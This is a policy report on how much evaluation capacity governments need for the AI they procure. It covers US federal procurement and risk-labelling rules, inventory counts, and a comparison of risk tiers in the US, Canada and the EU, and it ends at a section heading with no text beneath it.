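# How much evaluation capacity a government needs relative to the AI systems it procures

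## What governments buy and what evaluating it involves

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system that a government buys means testing and reviewing it for evidence on whether it is safe and works for its intended use. A government's evaluation capacity is the number of evaluations, at a stated depth, that it can do in a year with its staff, computing and access to the products. Demand for evaluations is growing. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, cites the Federal Chief Information Officer as saying that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. No official body has published a rule for how many evaluators a government needs for a given volume of purchases.

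In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte of California could not say exactly how much money the US Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre needed. He was sponsoring H.R. 9363, a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, was called CAISI at the time of the bill, and is now CAISSI. Obernolte thought it would have too many duties for that sum, so he offered an amendment in committee to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him telling colleagues that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The text before the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), also lets the centre appoint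 at most 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules. Obernolte wanted to remove that limit but withdrew his amendment on hiring too, because he could not yet name the right number.

Nobody on the committee seems to have thought $20 million was too much. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested that funding should perhaps go above even the proposed amendments, and promised to get the number right later. The House Science Committee then sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to none, with the $20 million still in it. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money comes through a separate appropriation. For fiscal 2026 that was $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By July Obernolte was saying that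 the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reported that a separate draft bill, which he and Representative Lori Trahan put out in June, would authorise that sum for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Obernolte therefore had his name on both the $20 million and the $100 million figures for the same centre in the same month.

To choose between them, the committee would have needed to know how many evaluations the centre must do, how thorough each must be, and what resources each requires. A government needs the same information to plan for the AI its agencies buy, most of which CAISSI has no duty to test.

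### Models, systems and use cases

It is not obvious what counts as one thing to evaluate. Suppose a software company sells a program that answers questions about welfare payments. It rents the language model inside the program from another company, say Claude or GPT, and has added written instructions, a searchable store of benefit rules and a screen for staff. Two agencies buy the program. A housing agency puts it on a public website, where it explains which form to fill in. A disability agency gives it to caseworkers, who load a claimant's file and get back a recommendation to approve or refuse the claim.

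The rented model is the base model, a general model on which many products run. The benefits tool is the AI system, meaning the whole product: the model plus the software, data and instructions around it. Each agency's purpose is a use case, the unit the US government uses to count its AI. The example has one base model, one system and two use cases. Official US texts make similar distinctions. The bill that the House Science Committee approved defines a model as a component of a system. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) about buying language models, directs agencies to seek documents on how a vendor manages risk at the level of the model, the system or the application.

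Tests of the base model measure how it behaves regardless of the product built around it, including how often it states falsehoods, how easily a user can persuade it to ignore its safeguards, and whether it would help with a cyberattack. One evaluator can run these tests once for each version, and every agency can use the results. But these tests don't cover anything the vendor added. If the store of benefit rules is a year out of date, even a perfectly truthful model will repeat last year's rules. Only a test of the complete system will catch that problem, or a fault that puts details from one claimant's file into another claimant's answer.

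To judge whether the tool is good enough to help refuse disability claims, an evaluator needs, besides a clean system test, past claims or close copies of them, the correct decision on each, and some observation of what caseworkers do with the recommendations. A wrong answer on the housing website means somebody has to fill in a second form, but at the disability agency somebody may lose their income. The disability agency's use would probably count as high-impact, the US federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Risk tiers are classes of use case that need the same depth of evaluation because an error would do similar harm.

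Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that their model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and that they expected more errors in regions unlike the ones in its training images. They could not have learned this from a good general score for image recognition. What to test for also depends on the use. For a language model that summarises cybersecurity incidents, OMB says truthfulness is likely to matter more than political neutrality.

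The levels matter for counting tests because agencies can share some tests but not others. In the benefits example, one model test serves both agencies, and one system test may serve both if they run the tool with the same settings and data. A use-case test serves only the agency that has that use. When the developer replaces the base model, both use cases may need re-evaluation, even though neither agency has changed anything.

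### Three stages of a purchase

The main US rules for buying AI are in OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It distinguishes between what agencies "must" do, what they "should" do, and what they are only encouraged to do. The table sorts the instructions relevant to evaluation by the three phases of a federal purchase.

| Stage | What OMB requires | What OMB recommends or encourages |
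|---|---|---|
| Before award: set requirements, study the market, invite bids | Identify foreseeable use cases. As far as practicable, judge early whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses, and disclose this to bidders. | Seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, where practicable. Write requirements around performance (strongly encouraged). |
| Award: compare bids, choose a vendor, sign | Test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". Include contract terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. | Consider a test environment on the agency's own network. Consider requiring notice of new AI features. Make vendors meet performance standards before they deploy a new version (encouraged). |
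| After award: deploy, oversee, close | Obtain an authorisation to operate, a security approval, before deployment. Oversee the system under the terms of the contract. | Evaluate periodically whether the system is worth its cost and risk. Decide what would justify ending its use. |

The duty to test products before signing a contract probably creates the most work. GAO's summary of the memorandum lists this testing among the things agencies are encouraged to do, but OMB's wording makes it a requirement: agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". There is no minimum amount of testing that counts as practicable, so an agency with nobody able to run a test could plausibly argue that testing was not practicable. If that argument holds, a shortage of evaluators reduces what the rule requires, and an agency can buy an untested product without breaking it.

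Under the rules on contract terms, an agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will meet in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. For the disability agency, this means a private set of past claims. A vendor who had seen those claims could tune the tool to get them right, and the score would then be a poor measure of how it handles new ones. The vendor must also give the agency the access and time to finish the evaluation. OMB also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor, but they must then watch the testing closely and require results detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

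M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and common commercial products with some AI embedded in them. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would likely be exempt, but would likely be covered if an agency used it mainly for its AI functions. The boundary is unclear, and it will move as vendors add AI to ordinary office software.

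For language models, OMB's December 2025 memorandum also requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents known as model, system or data cards, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. These requests are meant to check for truthfulness and political neutrality. The cards often include the developer's own test scores, which can save an evaluator some work on the base model but will not show whether the benefits tool reads a disability claim correctly.

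### Who can do the testing

The buying agency is the natural evaluator of a use case, because it has the past claims and knows what a correct decision looks like. But it often lacks staff with the technical expertise to do the work. Officials working on a system to support decisions on veterans' benefits told GAO that they had too little technical expertise and had struggled to set the criteria for choosing a vendor, a step that comes before any testing.

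A central purchasing body can do work that many agencies would otherwise repeat. In the United States, this body is the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chat models. GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. This works well for base models, but GSA is in a poor position to judge another agency's claims decisions.

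A national institute such as CAISSI has deeper technical skill but a different job. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also works with other agencies on evaluation methods and on evaluations. The document does not list routine testing of what agencies buy. Obernolte's bill would let the director evaluate "any relevant" AI system but would not require the centre to take on an agency's purchase. Even $100 million a year for CAISSI might therefore do little for the disability agency.

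Agencies can also hire outside firms to evaluate AI systems. The Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, has a contract for test and evaluation services. Hiring a firm avoids slow government recruitment, but someone in the agency still has to specify the tests and understand the results.

The last possible evaluator is the vendor, which knows the product best but has the most to gain from a good score. Vendor testing also depends on the contract. FEMA officials bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They then found that they could not require the vendor to test it after award. One purchase may well need several of these evaluators, with a central body testing the base model, the vendor supplying system tests, and the agency checking its own use.

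### How far the GAO review can be trusted

Much of what is publicly known about how US agencies test the AI they buy comes from this one audit, which GAO conducted from October 2024 to April 2026. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth: four at the Department of Homeland Security, four at the Department of Defense, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from those acquisitions, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, mainly about its government-wide work.

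The auditors picked the 13 to cover different kinds of AI, contract types, stages of purchase and effects on the public. GAO states that such a sample cannot be generalised. The sample can show that a problem occurs and how it comes about, but not what share of federal AI purchases have it.

The finding that officials from all five agencies had difficulty with testing and with access to experts also calls for some caution. The auditors started with challenges that a majority of the agencies had raised, grouped the most common into six areas, and then verified that each was an issue at all five. Agreement after a direct question is weaker evidence than five agencies volunteering the same complaint. All 44 contracts also predate M-25-22, so the review documents the difficulties that the memorandum was meant to address but gives almost no evidence on whether the memorandum has helped.

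### Staff, computing and access

Whoever does the testing needs the same three resources. The first is staff to design tests, run them, read the results and decide whether they are good enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that such people are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, so staff have to adapt or invent tests for many of the different systems they see.

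Computing is the cost of running the model on the test cases. It may be trivial for the housing agency's website, but it grows when a test has thousands of cases, repeats each one several times, or lets the model work through long tasks.

Access covers whatever the evaluator needs from others: an account on the system, permission to attack its safeguards, information on how the model works, and time before the purchase goes ahead. Agencies often buy from a reseller or from a company that has built the model into a larger product. OMB notes that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the original developer will cooperate through the intermediary. OMB's memorandum also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

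These resources can substitute for each other only a little. The disability agency needs both a vendor account and staff with time to use it, so ten more testers will not help if the vendor has not opened the account. An estimate therefore has to treat each resource separately before adding up the costs. For example, a government that starts or materially changes 1,000 AI use cases a year would need skilled work, computing and product access for each one. But many of the 1,000 will share a system or a base model, so the number of separate evaluations depends first on whether the government counts use cases, systems or base models.

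## Counting the systems that need evaluation

US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The list ranges from projects still in development to tools that agencies have already dropped, and an entry can stay on it for years, so the total can't be used as the number of evaluations needed in a year. To estimate that number, a planner has to know how many entries are new or have changed since last year, and to correct for AI that agencies never listed.

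### Why the growth figures differ

Government Executive reports that the list grew by 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%. The two figures start from different totals for 2024. On 17 December 2024, the day after the agencies' filing deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. It did not yet include those of the Justice Department (240), the Department of Transportation (66), the Department of Education (54) or the National Credit Union Administration (16). With these added, the total was 2,133 on 23 January 2025. The later count of 3,611 is 105% higher than the early total and 69% higher than the complete one.

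The 69% figure is the fairer comparison, because the 105% figure counts existing AI as new when agencies reported it late. Clare Martorana, then Federal Chief Information Officer, also relied on the early total, which covered only 37 agencies, when she claimed in *AI in Action* (2025) that federal AI use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. FedScoop reports a 2023 total of 710, so the complete 2024 total was three times as high.

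Even 69% probably overstates how much AI use grew in 2025. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, but a spokeswoman said its actual use had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA had started to list research and development projects it used to leave out. If NASA is left out of both years, the growth is 51%.

### AI that is not on the list

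OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the list. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to report at all, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems. These exclusions are fairly large. GAO reports that its auditors chose which defence purchases to study from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. An "activity" could cover several use cases, so the number can't simply be added to the 3,611. Agencies can also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about people. Brookings adds that the list does not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, tried to deploy.

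Common commercial products mostly don't have individual entries. OMB names 20 kinds of everyday use that an agency can report collectively, including drafting documents, writing code, summarising long reports and searching the agency's own information. If 50 offices use AI to write first drafts, the agency can report that once, but high-impact uses still need their own entries. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* lists the everyday uses in a separate spreadsheet, with an estimated number of licences for each category.

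One of these collective lines can cover a very large amount of use. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least one big chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. One test of the chatbot as the agency has set it up could cover all of those employees for routine drafting. But a general chatbot doesn't stop a caseworker from pasting in a disability claim and asking for a recommendation. That would be a new use case, probably a high-impact one, and the people who compile the inventory may never hear of it.

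Vendors also add AI that agencies did not request. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer service chatbot. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had not set a requirement for one. OMB tells agencies to list AI embedded in other software, but they can list only the features they know about. Contract terms that require vendors to notify agencies of new AI features would help, and OMB asks agencies to consider them.

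Audits have found gaps in what agencies do report. While GAO was selecting its 13 acquisitions, one agency's leaders suggested a recent AI use case that was not in the public inventory. In an earlier audit of fiscal 2022 inventories, GAO found that only five of 20 agencies had provided complete information for every use case. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The guidance has since improved, so those error rates may no longer hold, but agencies still compile the inventories themselves.

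### Entries that add little or no work

Many of the 3,611 entries are not in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, breaks them down by stage:

| Stage | Use cases | Evaluation work |
|---|---:|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | Needed before deployment, if the project gets that far |
| Pilot | 440 | Often a smaller test, with a full one if the agency expands the pilot |
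| Deployed | 1,040 | Needed again after a material change |
| Retired | 314 | None |
| No stage given | 338 | Unknown |

Agencies reported 1,480 use cases as running, including pilots, or 41% of the list. The list includes retired uses only because OMB asks agencies to report them for one more year after they end.

It is hard to say how many of the 1,479 projects in development will ever need a full evaluation. Agencies had retired three of the 13 acquisitions in GAO's sample by February 2026. One was a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, which the department dropped before it went into production. The other two were FEMA's tools for assessing disaster damage and drafting disaster plans. GAO did not choose the sample to be representative, so planners can't apply its retirement rate to all projects in development. But the retirements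 suggest that planners who budget a full evaluation for every project will budget for too many.

Some of the systems on the list are not purchases either. Brookings found that most 2025 entries had no details on who developed the system. Contractors had worked on about 63% of the more than 1,600 systems that had those details, and on 72% of those that were deployed. A tool that an agency builds itself still needs testing, though not as part of choosing a vendor.

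The biggest overcount probably comes from shared products. Government Executive found 102 use cases that rely on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude. If all 102 use the same assistant with the same settings, the government could test that system once and then do a much shorter check of each use. The work saved depends on how similar the installations are. Martorana reported that over 35% of AI in operation in 2024 ran on a platform the agency already had, or reused code or data from another use case. The share that could rely on a common system test is likely lower, because two systems can use the same data and fail in different ways.

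OMB's definition contributes to the problem. It describes a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, but leaves agencies to decide how specific to be. One office might enter Copilot once, while another might make separate entries for answering staff questions and analysing complaints. OMB also tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. But agencies can report 20 kinds of use collectively, and many ordinary uses of Copilot are among them. The figure of 102 may therefore overstate the number of systems and understate the number of uses.

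### Registers in other countries

Other governments' registers are much shorter than the American one, mainly because they count different things.

| Register | Entries | What agencies register | Main gap |
|---|---:|---|---|
| United States, 2025 list | 3,611 | Uses of AI at any stage, including retired ones | Defence, intelligence and most everyday commercial uses |
| Netherlands, January 2025 | 675 | Algorithms, sometimes several in one entry | No legal duty to register |
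| United Kingdom, April 2026 | 125 | Algorithmic tools within the scope of the standard | The 2025 publication target excluded public bodies attached to departments |

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It became mandatory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025. The government promised to publish a record by the end of that year for every tool within scope that departments had identified by March 2025. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the government kept this promise, and the register now has 125 records. But a department could meet this target and still have unrecorded tools that it had overlooked or had bought since March.

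The Dutch count of 675 comes from a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In the same letter, the government said it had asked its internal auditor to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Some entries are missing because of a backlog. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch tax office knew of 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people in mid-2025. It had processed 39 of them, which it grouped into 35 entries, and the other 45 were still waiting.

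Agencies may also not realise that a tool belongs in the register, which is a harder problem than a backlog because they cannot see it. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) is the Dutch interior ministry's response to a study of tools that pick out files for closer inspection. The researchers suspected that agencies did not recognise all of their tools as risk selection, because the line between ordinary selection and risk selection is unclear. The ministry had the same impression from its conversations with agencies. It warned that the study was too limited to generalise from, so this is evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how common it is.

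An outside survey can be a useful check on a register. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Dutch court of audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025, but a year later the research centre ADM+S found that many were hard to find or uninformative (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

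The US list has almost 29 times as many entries as the British one, but this hardly helps in judging which government has more AI to evaluate. A government that wants to use another country's count for its own planning should first check what was counted.

### From a list to a yearly number

A list shows what a government has at one moment, while evaluators need to know how much work arrives over a year. The work comes from three sources:

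**yearly evaluations = new use cases + existing use cases that changed materially + new versions of base models**

A change is material if it could plausibly overturn the result of the last evaluation. Replacing the base model, connecting a new source of data, or starting to use a drafting tool to recommend decisions would often qualify, but moving a button on the screen would not.

The formula adds up jobs of very different sizes, so multiplying the total by one average cost would be a mistake. It counts the evaluation of a new base model separately from any re-evaluation of the use cases that adopt it. A new version of the model behind the shared benefits tool, for example, adds one base-model evaluation and up to two use-case re-evaluations.

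The US list suggests that agencies added roughly 1,100 to 2,200 new AI use cases in 2025. Brookings could match more than 1,000 use cases between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. If only those carried over, about 2,600 of the 3,611 entries in 2025 were new. If all 2,133 entries from 2024 carried over, many of them under new names, only 1,478 were new. Both counts include around 400 entries that came from NASA's change in reporting, which the estimate of 1,100 to 2,200 leaves out.

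The range is this wide because researchers cannot reliably follow a use case from one year to the next. OMB requires an identification number for each use case but lets agencies delete that column from the public version, and FedScoop reports that some agencies do not keep the numbers. An agency with good internal records could count its new use cases exactly.

Material changes are harder to count. The fields agencies fill in for OMB include the vendor, the date a use began and the name of the system that received security approval, but not the base model, its version or the date of the last major change. An agency could fairly easily add those fields to its own inventory, and would then know which use cases to look at again when a developer replaces a model.

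Without them, the best available figure is a range. The 1,480 running use cases would add no re-evaluations if none changed materially in the next year, and 1,480 if each changed once. Adding new uses at the 2025 pace gives a total between 1,100 and about 3,700 evaluations, before any tests of base models. How often existing systems change therefore matters roughly as much as how fast agencies start new uses.

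### How often base models change

GAO writes that commercial developers are "continually updating" their AI, but it doesn't give a yearly number of releases. According to Brookings, the pace is fast enough that a pilot could be obsolete before the agency has expanded it.

The evaluation workload depends less on how often a model is updated than on how many use cases the rules require agencies to re-evaluate each time. Suppose Microsoft changed the model behind Copilot twice in a year and agencies treated both changes as material. If every affected use case had to be re-evaluated, the 102 Copilot entries would produce 204 re-evaluations. If the government instead tested Copilot once after each change and re-evaluated only the uses where results had shifted, it might need two system tests and a few dozen re-evaluations.

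Agencies may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Government Executive reported that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Any of the 25 listed uses of Claude that an agency wanted to continue would then need a different model and presumably a new evaluation. Such an order makes the re-evaluations due all at once, which is hard for a team that planned for a steady flow.

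### Volumes for the example government

The invented government starts or materially changes an assumed 1,000 use cases a year. That is slightly below the low estimate of 1,100 new uses for US civilian agencies, and it includes changes to existing uses, so the invented government uses distinctly less AI than the United States.

Another assumption is that the government also evaluates 40 base-model releases a year. Five developers that each released a new version every six or seven weeks would produce about that many. The 40 includes only versions that agencies use or are seriously considering, since there is little reason to test a model that nobody plans to buy.

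This gives 1,040 evaluations a year, made up of 1,000 of use cases and 40 of base models. The assumed 40 matters less to the total, because doubling it would add only 40 evaluations, as long as agencies did not have to re-evaluate more use cases as a result.

The figure of 1,000 new and changed uses a year depends heavily on which changes the government treats as material. Suppose 750 of its 1,500 active use cases run on language models, and each moves to a new model version twice a year. If every move triggered a re-evaluation, model updates alone would require 1,500 a year, more than the entire 1,000. The example therefore assumes that most version changes get only a quick repeat of earlier tests, and that an existing use case counts toward the 1,000 only if the results are worse or the agency has changed how it uses the system.

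## Sorting systems by risk

If a team with time for 120 thorough evaluations a year divided that time evenly among the example government's 1,000 use cases, each would get about an eighth of an evaluation. That is probably more than enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it might not even cover collecting the past claims needed to test the disability agency's claims tool. Governments therefore sort uses into risk tiers and spend most of their effort where an error would do serious harm. The United States, Canada and the European Union (EU) all do this, but they ask different questions and assign different people to answer them.

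### The United States: one label

The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB numbers M-25-21. The agency using the AI classifies it in two steps. An official first asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. If it is, the official asks whether that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something the memorandum protects, such as civil rights, access to jobs and housing, access to critical government services, health or critical infrastructure. If both answers are yes, the use is high-impact. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

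OMB also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official who promotes and oversees its AI. The Chief AI Officer can reverse any such decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each one.

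The label triggers seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible harms.
3. Monitor it for worse performance and unexpected effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
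7. Let users and the public give feedback.

The first three create most of the work for evaluators. The impact assessment also needs a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI, and a signature from whoever accepts the risk. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model can test it by sending it questions, or can give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method is easier, but it gives the vendor the test cases, so the agency can't safely reuse them.

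M-25-21 sets no minimum practices for uses that aren't labeled high-impact, so it has in effect only two tiers. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the Chief AI Officer has certified them, although agencies should still apply the practices where they can. This exemption could cover some of the 440 pilots on the 2025 list.

### Canada: a score and four levels

Canadian departments fill in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, sets the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

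Suppose a project scores 48 risk points, which is 28% of the maximum and puts it in Level II. With good enough safeguards, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the project moves down to Level I.

Outside review begins at Level II. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a project at Level II or III needs at least one expert reviewer, and one at Level IV needs at least two independent reports. Reviewers should normally have five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. They first check the department's questionnaire answers against the evidence. If the answers look wrong, they stop until the department has dealt with the problem. They then assess the documents on data, fairness, privacy, security and testing, but they don't have to reproduce the department's results, so the review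 is closer to an audit of the evaluation than to a second evaluation. Departments must test their systems and monitor the outcomes at every level, including Level I.

The department running the project scores the system. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the scoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change.

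The weights behind the numerical score are a matter of judgement, as the American test is, even though a score looks more objective. The questions about the decision and its impact are together worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would still be at Level II unless it scored points elsewhere. Questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. Oddly, a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows little about its vendor's model can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

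Canada's scheme covers more decisions than the American one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that make or support a decision affecting somebody's rights, privileges or interests, whether or not the AI was a principal basis for that decision.

### The European Union: the seller's intended purpose

In the EU, the company that puts an AI system on the market classifies it, and national authorities supervise the result. The law has four risk levels. The highest covers banned practices, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine of them, including social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, then limited-risk systems, which mainly have to be transparent, and then everything else.

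A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess for safety. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, and migration. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must make sure it meets requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

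A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label through a filter, explained in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The filter applies if the AI only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people can't use it. A tool that finds the relevant law for a benefits caseworker could qualify, but one that recommends a decision on the case could not. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect.

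None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Commission's draft guidelines give public authorities and their suppliers until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on how AI companies manage quality, had come out by October 2026, so it is hard to say how much testing a high-risk system will need.

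| | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The agency using the AI | The department running the project | The provider, usually the seller |
| Main question | Is the output a principal basis for a decision with serious effects? | How many risk points does the project score? | Is the intended purpose on the list, or is the AI part of a regulated product? |
| Tiers | High-impact or not | Levels I to IV | Banned, high, limited, minimal |
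| Work for serious uses | Seven minimum practices | Peer review from Level II, with more requirements at higher levels | Proof before sale that the system meets the law's requirements |
| In force | Deadline for existing uses was April 2026 | Now | High-risk rules from December 2027 |

The disability agency's claims tool would fall under Canada's scheme because it supports a decision. In the EU it would be high-risk, and if the vendor had sold it only for answering general questions, the agency could take on the provider's legal duties by using it for claims. In the United States the tool would be presumed high-impact, but the agency could argue that the caseworker's judgement was the real basis for the decision.

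### How US agencies use the label

The share of AI uses labeled high-impact varies widely among agencies. FedScoop puts it at 12% for the whole government in 2025, with most of those uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and NASA have the longest and second-longest inventories, but both reported very few high-impact uses. NASA's low share is understandable because most of its entries are research projects not yet in operation. A low share is harder to explain at HHS, which is responsible for public health.

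Agencies also decided that 110 uses in the presumed categories were not high-impact, about one for every four uses labelled high-impact. If all 110 had been labelled high-impact, the government-wide share of high-impact uses would have been 15%. Many of the agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

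Some agencies removed the label from uses around the April 2026 deadline for adopting the minimum practices. The timing looks suspicious, but officials would also have been looking closely at each use for the first time then, and some of the original labels may well have been wrong. The inventory can't show which explanation is right.

An outside check did find a disputed case at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September review by the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its inventory omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The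 agency accepted all six recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

Because the fraud tool was a pilot, it might have been exempt from the minimum practices even if it had been labeled correctly. But the exemption requires the Chief AI Officer to certify the pilot and keep a central record of it, which is difficult if the agency has not listed the pilot.

### The dispute over hiring

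The biggest recent argument about the label concerns recruitment. OMB presumes that the label applies to pre-employment screening and hiring, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring generally fall outside it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion from it, that review, not the AI's output, justifies the decision. Kupor applies this to drafting job announcements, but also to screening résumés, recommending which applicants to reject, and scoring and ranking candidates.

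The conditions are that officials can trace each score to the applicant's own answers and the scoring plan, and that they justify a decision by pointing to the application itself. Kupor says the use is high-impact if officials in practice just approve what the AI produces, regardless of the written procedure. The memo is OPM's interpretation, and M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict.

On paper, this exempts many hiring tools from the seven practices. But whether a tool should be exempt now depends on how officials use it. An official given a ranked list of 300 applications may read them all, or read the top 20 and skim the rest. Nobody can know which before deployment, and finding out requires sampling decisions and comparing them with the files. OPM asks for sampling and quality checks, particularly where a decision would remove an applicant. An agency that does these checks properly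 will save less evaluation work than the new classification suggests.

The European Commission cites software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. Under its draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid that label simply by requiring human involvement.

### Should the top tier be narrow?

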